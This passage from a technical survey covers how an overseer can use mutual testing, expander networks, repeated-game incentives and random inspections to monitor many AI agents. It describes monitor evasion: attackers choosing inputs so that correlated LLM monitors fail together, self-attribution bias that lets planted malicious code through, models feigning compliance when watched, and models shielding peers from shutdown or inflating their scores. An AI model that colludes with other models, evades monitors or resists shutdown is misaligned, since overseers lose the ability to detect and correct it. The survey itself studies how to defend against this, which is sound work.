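All these designs fix the tests in advance. According to Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022), in *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors*, researchers began in 1984 to let each test depend on earlier results. If any agent can test any other, this saves a great deal:

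1. Start a line with any agent.
2. Have the last agent in the line test a new one. If the report is favourable, the new agent joins the end of the line. If not, remove both agents. Whenever the line is empty, start it again with the next agent.
3. When no new agents are left, have the last agent in the line test everyone else.

Each removed pair contains at least one corrupt agent, so truthful agents remain a majority in the line, and at least one is left at the end. Its favourable report on the next agent is correct, so that agent is truthful too, and so on to the end of the line. The procedure takes fewer than 2,000 tests for 1,000 agents. It is slow, however, because the tests in the second step have to happen one after another. At ten minutes each, they would take almost a week.

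### Classifying almost everyone by mutual approval

Alon, Mossel and Pemantle (2018), in *Corruption Detection on Networks*, fix the tests in advance but allow the overseer to leave a few agents unclassified. The monitoring graph then has to be a good expander, a network with few links per agent in which every fairly small group has many neighbours outside it. To classify all but 5% of 1,000 agents, two conditions are enough:

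- Any group of up to 100 agents has more neighbours outside the group than it has members.
- Any 50 agents have at least one link to any 250 others.

If truthful agents outnumber corrupt ones by even one, the overseer can then classify more than 950 agents with certainty. Random networks meet these conditions if each agent has enough links. The number needed depends on the share of agents the overseer is willing to leave unclassified, not on how many agents there are.

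In the simplest version, linked agents test each other. The proof goes as follows:

1. Keep only the links where both agents report that the other is truthful. These links divide the agents into groups.
2. Everyone in a group has the same type. If one of two linked agents is truthful, its approval of the other is correct. If one is corrupt, the other has approved a corrupt agent and so must be corrupt too.
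3. Truthful neighbours always approve each other, so only a lack of links can split the truthful into separate groups. On the expander above, at most 50 truthful agents can fall outside the largest truthful group.
4. If more than 550 agents are truthful, that group has more than 500 members. The corrupt agents are too few to form a group of that size, so the overseer knows that its members are truthful.
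5. The reports of this group reveal the type of everyone its members have tested, which leaves fewer than 50 agents unclassified.

Seven agents that all test each other are enough to show the method. A, B, C and D are truthful, while E, F and G are corrupt. F tries to look honest by approving the truthful agents and accusing G.

| Reports by | On A, B, C and D | On E | On F | On G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
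| A, B, C and D | Truthful | Corrupt | Corrupt | Corrupt |
| E | Corrupt | – | Truthful | Truthful |
| F | Truthful | Truthful | – | Corrupt |
| G | Corrupt | Truthful | Truthful | – |

F's praise for A creates no link because A accuses F. Mutual approval joins A, B, C and D in one group. E has mutual approval with both F and G, so those three form the other. An overseer that knows only that most agents are truthful can conclude that the group of four is truthful. This took 42 tests, but the circular design, in which each agent tests the next three, needs only 21.

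Counting votes would also have worked, because every truthful agent has at least three favourable reports and every corrupt one has at most two. Counting is less safe when each agent has only a few testers, since most of an agent's testers may happen to be corrupt.

The method is fast when the truthful have a clear majority, because the overseer only has to find the groups, which takes time proportional to the number of links. A narrow majority can make the problem much harder. Suppose 1,000 agents form one group of 480, another of 470, and 50 agents who are each alone. Either large group could be the truthful one. The truthful agents must consist of whole groups that have no links to one another in the monitoring graph and together have more than 500 members. Alon and colleagues prove that on an expander only one of the two large groups can belong to such a combination, but finding that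 combination may require checking up to 2^50 subsets of the single agents. They also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a consistent truthful majority exists, even on expanders.

When few agents are corrupt, a much sparser network is enough. Alon and colleagues show that if 100 of 1,000 agents are corrupt, it is sufficient for every group of 100 agents to have at least one link to every group of 700 others. A random network with ten links per agent almost certainly meets this condition. An overseer that knows at most 100 agents are corrupt can then identify more than 800 truthful ones. Their reports show whether the remaining agents are truthful or corrupt, leaving fewer than 100 unidentified.

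With 10% of agents corrupt, the costs compare as follows:

| Goal | Tests for 1,000 agents | Tests for 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Find every corrupt agent, with tests fixed in advance | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Classify more than 90% of agents, with tests fixed in advance | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Find one corrupt agent, with tests fixed in advance | 1,198 | 11,998 |
| Find every corrupt agent, choosing tests one at a time | Under 2,000 | Under 20,000 |

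When the number of agents grows tenfold, finding every corrupt agent with fixed tests takes a hundred times as much work, while the other three cases take about ten times as much.

### Why a ring fails

Suppose 100 agents form a ring and each tests its two neighbours. Every tenth agent is corrupt and accuses both neighbours. This divides the other 90 into ten stretches of nine. Within each stretch, neighbours approve one another, and the agent at each end accuses the corrupt agent next to it.

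The overseer knows only that at least 81 agents are truthful, so up to 19 may be corrupt. Any stretch of nine could be corrupt along with the ten agents between the stretches, which makes exactly 19. The nine would then approve one another and accuse the agents at either end, just as they do now. Since this is possible for every stretch, the overseer can't certify any agent as truthful.

The overseer can still identify the ten corrupt agents between the stretches. If one of them were truthful, the stretches on both sides would have to be corrupt. That makes 18 corrupt agents, and the remaining reports would require at least nine more. The overseer can therefore identify ten corrupt agents without clearing any truthful ones. If the overseer knew that at least 82 agents were truthful, no stretch could be corrupt, and the overseer could clear all 90 agents in the stretches.

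The ring is a poor expander because a stretch of agents of any length has only two neighbours outside it. Alon and colleagues prove that the same attack works on any network that breaks into small pieces when a small share of its agents is removed. This includes large grids and other large networks that can be drawn on a flat surface without crossing links. On a large enough grid, the overseer may be unable to certify a single agent as truthful even if 99% of them are.

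### Networks that already exist

An overseer can't always change who tests whom. For example, a regulator may be able to audit a bank that can't audit the regulator. *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* (Jin, Mossel and Ramnarayan, 2019) therefore takes the network as given. It measures how much corruption the network can tolerate by its critical number, which is the smallest number of corrupt agents that can prevent the overseer from certifying even one truthful agent.

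The critical number depends on how easily the network breaks apart. For any size k, let S(k) be the smallest number of agents whose removal leaves no connected piece with more than k members. The corrupt side can take over those S(k) agents and one piece, as in the ring, so the critical number is at most S(k) + k. Jin and colleagues prove that it is also at least half the smallest value of S(k) + k. In the ring of 100, that value is 10 + 9 = 19, so the critical number is between 10 and 19.

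In a star of 100 agents, the critical number is two. Suppose the hub is corrupt and accuses all the outer agents, and all of them accuse the hub. If two agents may be corrupt, the hub must be one, but the other could be any of the 99 outer agents. The star is among the worst networks when the monitor may lie, even though a single honest monitor can watch everyone in it.

Their method for finding a truthful agent is simple:

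1. Find two linked agents where at least one accuses the other, and remove both.
2. Repeat until no accusations remain.
3. Treat the largest connected group that is left as truthful.

Each removed pair contains at least one corrupt agent, so at least half of the removed agents are corrupt. Among the seven agents above, the overseer might remove A with E, B with F and C with G. That leaves D, whose reports then reveal everyone's type.

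The method takes time proportional to the number of links and always works when the number of corrupt agents is at most half the critical number. The overseer doesn't need to know how many agents are corrupt or what the critical number is. When the number of corrupt agents is between half the critical number and the critical number, Jin and colleagues have no fast method and suspect that none exists.

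The paper's title refers to the attacker's problem of choosing which agents to corrupt. Under a standard conjecture, it is NP-hard to find a set of agents that can hide every truthful agent, even if the set may be any fixed multiple of the smallest possible size. This gives a real network little protection, because a fast method can find a set whose size exceeds the smallest by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of agents. In a star network, the hub is obviously the agent to corrupt. Jin and colleagues concede that real auditing networks may be easy to attack, for instance when a few powerful offices can be audited only by each other. The overseer can use the same fast method to find its network's weak points, then add tests around them or inspect those agents itself.

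### Mistakes, hidden behaviour and changing types

One mistake by a truthful agent can ruin the mutual approval method. Suppose that A wrongly approves E, and E approves A in return. The two groups then merge into a group of seven, which has a majority even though three of its members are corrupt. The overseer could notice that B, C and D still accuse E, but the proof gives no rule for deciding whom to believe. Wrong accusations do less harm when the truthful group has spare links, because they only remove some of the links that hold it together.

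In the network with ten links per agent, truthful agents test corrupt ones about 900 times. If they miss corruption 1% of the time, about nine corrupt agents receive a wrong approval. Alon and colleagues leave errors by truthful agents as an open question. Thulasiraman and Su describe older methods that tolerate errors by combining several testers per agent with repeated tests. These methods classify every agent correctly with high probability, but repeating a test helps little if the tester makes the same mistake each time.

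Language models make repeatable mistakes. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions for risk or correctness. The models rated an action more leniently when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted malicious instruction. Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. An overseer should therefore have an agent test others in a new conversation, even when the tester is a copy of the agent being tested.

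The model also assumes that a test reveals an agent's type. A circuit that adds wrongly may fail every test, but a corrupt software agent can behave well while it is being tested. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports experiments in which models protected other models from shutdown without being told to, and some pretended to comply only when they expected to be monitored. If a test can't distinguish the two types, even a truthful tester will approve corrupt agents.

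Finally, each agent's type has to stay the same while the tests run. An agent that is truthful on Monday and compromised on Tuesday can receive correct but conflicting reports. Running all the tests at once reduces this problem, which favours the fixed designs over the slow one-at-a-time method. Simultaneous tests don't help if an agent's type depends on its input. For example, a monitor may judge a thousand invoices correctly and still be fooled by the next one. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, points out that an attacker can determine which monitors will fail by choosing what they read.

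### When monitors fail together

The theorems hold even when corrupt agents coordinate, so errors need not be independent. But corrupt agents must be a minority, which is much harder to ensure when agents share errors. If each of 1,000 agents had an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance of a corrupt majority would be practically zero. If 600 of them ran the same model, a single input that caused that model to err could corrupt all 600.

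Using different models to check one another helps less than it might seem, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors were more alike when the models shared a developer or architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

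Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The study compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and calculated the number of effective votes as

k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similarly correlated judges would provide only about 2.6.

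The panel of nine judges was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. People often disagree on questions like these, so monitors might do better on clear-cut misconduct. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors, even between language models and a different kind of judge.

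Models also tend to favour answers from their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of models compare pairs of answers. Each family's judge gave that family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for human judgments of quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers from one to eight, and placed those from their own family 1.27 places higher than other judges did. Some of that gap may come from judges preferring their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025), however, found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones.

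Most of this favouritism is probably not deliberate. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that models are poor at recognising their own output. Awuni and colleagues found that judges tended to support text they could easily predict, and that adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. However, Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists inflated scores among the ways models have protected one another.

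In mutual testing, the most dangerous errors are wrong approvals, and models seem especially likely to make them when checking models like themselves. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and found that each accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models and found that checking works better across families than within one. An overseer should therefore place testing links between different families where it can, even if that leaves fewer links.

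Zanolini also restates the majority condition to allow for shared failures, using a rule from distributed computing for monitors that all check the same fact. The overseer lists the sets of monitors that might fail together, rather than counting monitors. A reliable decision is possible only if no two of these sets together include every monitor. The overseer then accepts a verdict once it comes from a group of monitors that couldn't all have failed at the same time.

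Suppose ten monitors check a payment. Six run model P, two run model Q and two run model R, and an attacker can fool only one model at a time. If the six approve the payment and the other four reject it, a majority vote would wrongly approve it. The overseer should believe the four, because they run two different models and can't all have been fooled. If the monitors ran only P and Q and the two models disagreed, the overseer couldn't tell which had been fooled, so no rule could both stop every fraud and let every correct payment through. Requiring all the monitors to approve would still stop fraud, but an attacker could then block a correct payment by fooling one model.

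This works only if the list is right. All nine of Kohli's judges got the same 51 questions wrong, which suggests that a list based only on model families will often be too optimistic. Shared evidence matters too. In Zanolini's tests on payment approvals, the false evidence that led monitors to approve a fraud misled only those that read the same source. Giving monitors separate records to check can therefore provide protection that changing the model does not. A simple program that compares payment details with those records also helps, because an attacker can't persuade it to ignore a mismatch.

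The overseer does not have to rely on a majority if it can establish independently that one agent is truthful, for example through a thorough human inspection. Every agent that this one approves is then truthful, as is every agent those approve, and so on. Among the seven agents, inspecting A would be enough to classify the rest even if D were corrupt too. In a sparser network, the overseer would need to inspect one agent in each truthful group it wanted to identify. A single wrong approval could still lead the overseer to trust corrupt agents, so it would help to inspect some of the newly approved agents too.

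## How connections and incentives affect peer monitoring

The tests in the previous section treat every agent as either truthful or corrupt, but a self-interested agent reports what it sees only when it benefits from doing so. If such agents see only their neighbours and depend on one another to pass reports on, whether they keep to an agreement depends on the links between them and on what each stands to gain.

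### Repeated games and folk theorems

In a repeated game, the same players meet repeatedly, so each can respond to what the others did earlier. *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring* (Ben-Porath and Kahneman, 2002) gives the example of two partners who can each work or shirk. Each earns 1 per period if both work and 0 if both shirk. If only one shirks, the shirker earns 2 and the other loses 1. In a single period, each partner earns more by shirking, whatever the other does. Over many periods, they can agree to work until one shirks and then never work again.

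This agreement holds if the players are patient enough. The discount factor, δ, measures patience as the value a player puts on a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now. Working forever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ), while shirking is worth 2 now and nothing afterwards. Working is therefore at least as good as shirking if δ is 0.5 or more.

Folk theorems generalise this example. They show that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome they can produce together, provided it gives each player more than the worst payoff the others could force on it. No player gains by departing from its strategy while the others keep to theirs. The theorems don't require the outcome to be good for anybody else, so the retailer's agents could use the same threats to stop one another from reporting errors to the overseer.

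The basic theorems also assume that every player sees what all the others do and uses no resources in watching them. Both assumptions are unrealistic for a thousand agents.

### Two routes for every report

*A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) uses the same graph for monitoring and communication. Agents see only their neighbours' actions, send messages only to neighbours, and may lie. Benso's theorem states that a folk theorem holds exactly when the graph is 2-connected, meaning that it stays connected if any single agent drops out.

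Benso credits Renault and Tomala's *Repeated proximity games* (1998) with proving that 2-connectedness is necessary. In the working-paper version, Renault and Tomala explain that the condition means no agent is essential for communication. Laclau, in *Local Communication in Repeated Games with Local Monitoring*, had already proved the result for four players who must carry out their threats even when punishing lowers their own payoffs, and Benso extends it to any number of players.

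A star fails the condition. If an outer agent breaks the agreement, only the hub sees it. The hub can suppress the report if punishing would reduce its own payoff, or it can invent a violation and have an innocent agent punished. The outer agents can't check what the hub reports. In a ring, every report can travel in two directions, so no single agent can stop it. A star of 100 agents has 99 links, like any other tree of that size, and a ring has 100. One link more than the minimum needed to connect the agents is therefore enough to meet the condition, if the designer can choose where all the links go.

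Repairing an existing graph can take more links. The six agents A to F from the first section form a tree in which B, C and F have one link each. Adding links B–F and C–F makes the graph 2-connected.

In *On the Effectiveness of Punishments in a Repeated Epidemic Dissemination Game*, Vilaça and Rodrigues (2013) study peer-to-peer programs that forward messages to one another. They point out that a program can block accusations against itself, so reports need paths that avoid the accused program. They also find that retaliation by the cheated neighbour alone is a weak incentive to cooperate when messages spread reliably, whereas punishment by all the cheater's neighbours works nearly as well as possible.

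### How a report gets past a liar

If ten agents are numbered around a ring and agent 1 breaks the agreement, agents 2 and 10 see it, and the other seven have to learn about it from messages. Benso's protocol divides the time after the violation into blocks of 17 periods. Agents that know about the violation repeat the culprit's name in every period. Each message also carries a new random number, or key, that only the sender's neighbours receive.

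Suppose agents 3 and 9 have heard the news, and agent 3 now passes it to agent 4. Agent 4 accepts the report after nine repetitions, unless the key from the first repetition has by then reached it from the other direction. Only agents 2 and 4 received that key, so its arrival means that agent 2 has accused agent 3 of lying. If agent 3 is lying, agent 2 sends the key the long way round, and it reaches agent 4 by the ninth repetition.

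A liar can also try to stop a true report. Agents 2 and 3 must together lie in at least nine of a block's 17 periods to keep agent 4 from learning the truth. Agent 3 can lie by changing its report, and agent 2 by falsely denouncing it. Agents 9 and 10 must also lie at least nine times to keep agent 8 from learning the truth. Stopping both reports would take at least 18 lies, but the theorem assumes that at most one agent lies in any period, which allows only 17 per block. At least one more agent therefore learns the truth in each block, so seven blocks, or 119 periods, are enough for everybody to learn it.

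This count appears to have a gap in the first block, where the only informed agents are 2 and 10 and the agent behind both is agent 1, the culprit. Agent 1 receives both their keys and can denounce both in the same period, so nine lying periods would be enough to stop the news in both directions. The proof treats these lies as if two different agents told them. The protocol seems to need an extra rule for the accused agent's own messages. The 2-connectedness condition is better supported than the protocol, since Renault and Tomala had reached it before.

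### The price in delay

If m is the length of the longest cycle in the graph, the protocol runs for (m − 3)(2m − 3) periods, and punishment begins only after that. The delay matters because a violator keeps its gain until then. Suppose an agent earns 1 per period by cooperating, 2 while it gets away with a violation, and 0 forever once punishment begins. The patience needed for cooperation is then:

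| Network | Links | Longest cycle | Periods of reporting | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 10 | 10 | 10 | 119 | 0.994 |
| Ring of 100 | 100 | 100 | 19,109 | 0.99996 |
| Two hubs, each linked to the same 98 outer agents | 196 | 4 | 5 | 0.91 |

The ring of 100 needs more than five hours to spread the news if a period lasts one second, and 52 years if it lasts a day. A star with a second hub needs five periods, but it has nearly twice as many links as the ring. Replacing a single link can also nearly double the time. Among the six agents A to F, the news spreads in 14 periods with the links B–F and C–F, but takes 27 if C–D replaces C–F.

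The formula describes this protocol rather than the best possible one. It depends on the longest cycle even if much shorter routes exist. With 100 agents all linked to one another, it would still give 19,109 periods, even though every agent would see the violation immediately.

Delays in reporting can limit peer monitoring even if nobody lies. *Repeated Games Played in a Network* (Kinateder, 2006) assumes that agents pass on news truthfully, one link per period. A folk theorem still holds, but at some levels of patience the agents may be able to sustain fewer outcomes than if they learned everything immediately. Vilaça and Rodrigues similarly conclude that the periods in which neighbours punish a violator should overlap for at least about as long as the slowest report takes to arrive.

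### When several relays lie together

Benso's theorem allows the liar to change from period to period, but allows only one at a time. Benso conjectures that handling k simultaneous deviators would require a 2k-connected graph, which stays connected after any 2k − 1 agents are removed. Benso leaves coalitions as an open problem.

Benso cites 1993 work by Danny Dolev and colleagues on sending messages past faulty relays. If t relays may lie together, 2t + 1 routes that share no relay are enough to deliver a message, because the liars can corrupt at most t copies and the receiver can believe the majority. With only 2t routes, the true version and a false one could each arrive t times. Benso's protocol can deliver a message despite one liar using two routes instead of three, because each sender's neighbours hear its messages and can denounce it.

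In a k-connected graph, every agent needs at least k links, so the lowest possible numbers of links for 1,000 agents are:

| Agents lying at once | Links, by Benso's condition | Links, for a majority of routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 3,000 (conjectured) | 3,500 |
| 10 | 10,000 (conjectured) | 10,500 |

The retailer's 3,000 links would be just enough for three deviators under Benso's conjecture, but only if every agent had exactly six links and the links were well arranged.

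Agents may not need so many routes if they have better ways to communicate. Ben-Porath and Kahneman (1996), in *Communication in repeated games with private monitoring*, show that if players can make public announcements, it is enough for two others to observe each player. An overseer could support such announcements with a notice board where every agent can read and post messages but none can edit them. Wolitzky (2015), in *Communication with tokens in repeated games on networks*, shows that agents who can pass tokens as well as messages don't need a 2-connected network.

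### How often to inspect

Once a report arrives, the penalty still has to outweigh the gain. Suppose an agent gains g from a violation, an inspector catches it with probability p, and being caught costs the agent P. An agent that cares only about the average result is deterred if

pP ≥ g

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 200, inspecting 5% of agents at random is enough, and the retailer can inspect 10%. If inspectors recognise only a share d of the violations they look at, the condition becomes pdP ≥ g. For a gain of 10, the share of agents to inspect is then:

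| Penalty | Inspectors miss nothing | They miss one in five | They miss half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 6.25% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 50 | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| 20 | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 5 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

The retailer's inspections deter violations at a penalty of 100 only if inspectors miss nothing. If the penalty is 5, even inspecting every agent doesn't deter violations, because an agent that is always caught still gains more from violations than it loses in penalties.

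False alarms also weaken deterrence, because an agent that may be punished anyway has less reason to behave. If inspectors catch 80% of the violations they look at but also penalise 10% of the innocent agents they inspect, a violation raises an inspected agent's chance of punishment by only 70 percentage points. With a penalty of 200, the inspection rate needed to deter violations rises from 6.25% to 7.1%.

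Delay has a larger effect. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 200 that arrives 120 periods later, as in the ring of ten, is worth about 60 today. Perfect inspectors would then need to check about 17% of agents instead of 5%. In the ring of 100, the penalty would arrive so late that this agent would ignore it.

Punishing the whole group avoids having to identify the culprit, but *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) shows that it works badly in large groups when agents make mistakes. Suppose each agent makes a mistake in 1% of periods and a shared alarm shows only that somebody has made one. With ten agents, the alarm sounds in about 10% of periods. With 1,000, it sounds almost every period whatever any one agent does, so no agent has a reason to take care. Raising the alarm's threshold doesn't solve the problem, because one agent's conduct then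 rarely decides whether the alarm sounds. The paper proves that collective punishment can support cooperation only if patience grows exponentially with the size of the group. It finds that random audits followed by individual penalties work far better and are close to the best possible design.

A Canadian cartel of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers monitors each member's sales, and can search the premises of those who break its rules, impound their syrup and fine them. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) finds that players in a large group behave almost as if each period were the only one when the signals reveal very little about any single player.

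### Why inspectors stop looking

So far, the overseer has set p. If the inspectors are agents with interests of their own, p depends on their choices. Inspection takes effort, and if everybody behaves, the inspectors find nothing. An inspector that expects good behaviour can therefore skip the inspection and report that all is well. Once the other agents realise this, they have no reason to behave.

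Suppose each inspection costs the inspector 2 and finding a violation earns it 40. Inspecting is worthwhile only if at least 5% of agents are violating the rules. Violations therefore tend to settle around 5%, because inspectors look less often below that level and more often above it. Raising the penalty on violators doesn't change this rate. Doubling the penalty from 200 to 400 only halves how often inspectors need to look to keep violators in check. Raising the inspectors' reward from 40 to 200 reduces violations to 1%, but it also gives inspectors a stronger reason to report violations that didn't happen.

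Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2008), in *The folk theorem for repeated games with observation costs*, note that ordinary threats such as "cooperate until someone cheats" fail when observation is costly, because everyone expects cooperation in the first period, so nobody looks and cheating in that period goes unseen. The problem is worse when nobody can tell whether someone else has looked.

Ben-Porath and Kahneman solve it by giving inspectors something unpredictable to find. In their two-partner example, time is divided into segments of, say, 100 periods:

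1. Each partner secretly picks one period in which to observe the other.
2. Each also secretly picks two periods in which to do the opposite of what the plan prescribes.
3. At the end of the segment, both announce at the same time when they departed from the plan, when they observed the other, and what they saw.
4. If the announcements conflict, both partners shirk forever.

If a partner doesn't look but claims to have seen the plan followed, it has a 2% chance of being wrong. A partner that departs from the plan in extra periods has at least a 1% chance of being caught. These chances are small, but the prospect of losing all future cooperation is enough to deter a patient partner.

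The arrangement keeps the average cost of monitoring low even when a single observation is costly. If one observation costs 4, four times what a partner earns in a period of joint work, the average over 100 periods is only 0.04 per period. The partners must again be patient. For an average payoff of 0.8 per period, the proof needs a discount factor above roughly 0.9999.

When two players' announcements conflict, the others can't tell who lied, so both players have to be punished. With three or more players, punishing the same pair repeatedly may be impossible, because the actions that hurt one of them most may not hurt the other. Ben-Porath and Kahneman therefore assign new monitors after every conflict, so that the next conflict involves a different pair.

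In their 2004 working paper, Miyagawa and colleagues show how to motivate monitoring without announcements. Players occasionally commit minor violations at random, and a public lottery sometimes requires everyone to observe everyone else. The lottery may then select one player for an examination, in which it has to show through its next action that it knows what another player did. A referee gets a noisy signal of the answer and gives its judgment through its own action. Players that didn't look sometimes answer wrongly and lose future payoffs. The theorem holds however much observation costs, because players can look less often when the cost is higher.

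An overseer of software agents can apply the basic idea more simply by planting harmless violations and checking whether the monitors report them. This works only if monitors can't distinguish planted violations from real ones. In *Managing Information Production in Teams*, Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2024) study a principal that pays agents to gather information and report it truthfully. When tasks and payments involve no chance, the best design is a chain in which agents check one another. A chain isn't 2-connected, but it doesn't need to be here because the agents report directly to the principal.

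### Simulations of costly vigilance

These theorems show that patient players can sustain monitoring, but not that ordinary players will start to monitor each other. *On the evolution of cooperation under social pressure in multiplex networks* (Pereda, 2018) simulates 1,000 agents that follow simple rules. Each agent plays a game similar to the partners' game with each of its neighbours, and tends to copy neighbours who earn more. A cooperator becomes vigilant when enough of its neighbours are vigilant, and vigilant agents reduce their neighbours' temptation to cheat.

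Free vigilance increased cooperation considerably. Pereda then made it cost 25%, 50% or 75% of the reward for mutual cooperation. Unless every agent was vigilant, a higher cost reduced cooperation, and full cooperation broke down at a lower level of temptation to defect. Denser vigilance networks also reduced cooperation, because an agent with many neighbours needed more of them to be vigilant before it became vigilant too.

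In the main simulations, agents couldn't stop being vigilant once they had started, so the model leaves out the inspector's temptation to stop looking. In a variant without costs, agents stopped being vigilant when too few of their neighbours were, and vigilance then promoted cooperation only where agents needed little encouragement to join in.

*Compelled to do the right thing* (Laguna, Abramson and Iglesias, 2012) reports a more hopeful result from a different model of imitation. Among 1,000 agents, one monitor per 100 almost eliminated the cases in which everyone settled on the wrong behaviour. But those monitors cost nothing, never took bribes and always persuaded the agents they met. The two simulations suggest that a few outside monitors can accomplish a lot if somebody else pays for them and keeps them honest.

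### Which premises hold for software agents

Some premises of peer monitoring suit software well, because programs can exchange reports using few resources, draw random numbers for secret inspection times, and log most of their actions. *Accountability in Dynamic Networks* (Vilaça and Rodrigues, 2016) applies folk theorems to programs that exchange data, where sending data uses bandwidth and receiving it is valuable. The paper lists three conditions: agents gain more from taking part than they lose, nobody knows when the interactions will end, and agents learn enough about one another's past conduct.

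They also show that accountability can fail when the links between agents change. If one agent cheats another, the victim must be able to inform some third agent that will later interact with the cheater. Some networks formed by file-sharing systems such as BitTorrent don't meet this condition, because users interact often with others who share their interests and rarely with anyone else. Software agents that work together on one job and then separate could have the same problem.

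It is harder to assume that agents are patient. A language-model agent that exists for one task has no future dealings to protect, and threats also become less effective when agents know the interaction is about to end. But a company that runs agents for years loses business if others refuse to deal with its agents, so the relevant discount factor may be the company's.

The penalty also has to matter to whoever makes the decision. Deducting 200 from an agent's budget deters it only if the agent takes its budget into account, which it may not. An owner that pays the fine can retrain or replace the agent, but that changes future behaviour by selecting among agents, which is closer to the imitation in the simulations than to deterrence. It is also doubtful that agents act only in their own interest. In the shutdown experiments, models protected other models without being told to, which suggests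 that some agents might shield a violator even if they gain nothing by it.

A penalty also works only if the agent keeps a lasting identity. If an agent can return under a new name at a cost of 3, it can't lose much more than 3, however large the nominal penalty. If it gains 10 by breaking the rules, it would do so even under constant inspection. Tying each agent to a registered owner, or requiring a deposit of at least g/p before it can act, makes the penalty a deterrent again. For a gain of 10 and an inspection rate of 5%, the minimum deposit is 200.

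The assumption that at most one agent deviates at a time is the least convincing one for software agents. Copies of one model can all fail on the same input, and the roughly 700 agents in the OpenAI breach worked together. A second route protects against one dishonest relay, but if the relays on both routes run the same model, a single fault could block both routes.

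## Monitoring with limited communication

Even honest agents need a way to get their reports to the overseer. Suppose 10,000 agents each send 2 kilobytes of records a second to one collector. The collector receives 20 megabytes a second, or about 1.7 terabytes a day. An ordinary gigabit connection can carry about six times that, but not the load from ten times as many agents or records ten times as long. And if the collector breaks, the overseer receives no reports.

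The number of messages between agents can grow much faster than the number of agents. If each of 10,000 agents sends its status to every other agent, one round takes 10,000 × 9,999 messages, or about 100 million. If each agent instead checks on one other agent, a round takes 10,000 checks plus the replies. Making the group ten times larger multiplies the all-to-all messages by about 100 but the single checks only by ten.

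### Finding agents that have stopped

A protocol called SWIM uses single checks to find agents that have crashed or lost their connection. Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017), in *Lifeguard*, know of groups with more than 6,000 members that run it. Every member repeats the same steps, by default once a second in their version:

1. Pick one other member at random and send it a short message, called a ping.
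2. If no reply arrives in time, ask several other members to ping the same target and pass on any reply. This guards against a fault on one route.
3. If there is still no reply by the end of the period, mark the target as suspected and spread the news.
4. If the target announces that it is alive before a deadline, drop the suspicion. Otherwise, declare it failed.

Members spread updates by gossip, attaching them to the pings and replies they already send, so basic SWIM needs no extra messages for them.

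The number of messages per member, the rate of false alarms and the expected time until a member first detects a failure don't depend on the size of the group. A crashed member receives about one ping per period on average, whether the group has 100 members or 10,000. The chance that no member pings it in a given period is about 37%, so the first failed check comes after 1.6 periods on average. The time needed to inform every member does grow, but only with the logarithm of the group's size, so it only doubles between 100 members and 10,000. Purely random choices could leave a crashed member unchecked for a long time, so in practice each member works through a shuffled list of all the others, which limits the wait.

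Slow members cause false alarms. Dadgar and colleagues ran SWIM on 100 virtual machines and found that overloading just one caused false alarms. When they overloaded four, healthy machines reported other healthy machines as failed hundreds of times. A machine that is slow to process messages is also slow to process the announcements that would clear a suspect. Lifeguard, their extension, makes each member track signs of its own slowness, such as missing replies, and wait up to nine times as long when these signs accumulate. It produced no false alarms until 16 machines were overloaded.

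A language-model agent may spend minutes on one step, so a separate program on its machine should answer the pings. A reply then shows only that the machine is running, and an agent that is stealing data can reply as promptly as any other. SWIM also relies on honest members, since it doesn't prevent a member from reporting a reply it never received.

### Local thresholds

Often the overseer only needs to know whether a total has reached a limit. Suppose 100 sites each watch 100 agents, and the overseer wants an alarm when the agents have made 10,000 purchases in total. Each site sends no message until it has counted 100 purchases. As long as no site has sent a message, the total is at most 100 × 99 = 9,900, so the overseer knows it is below the limit.

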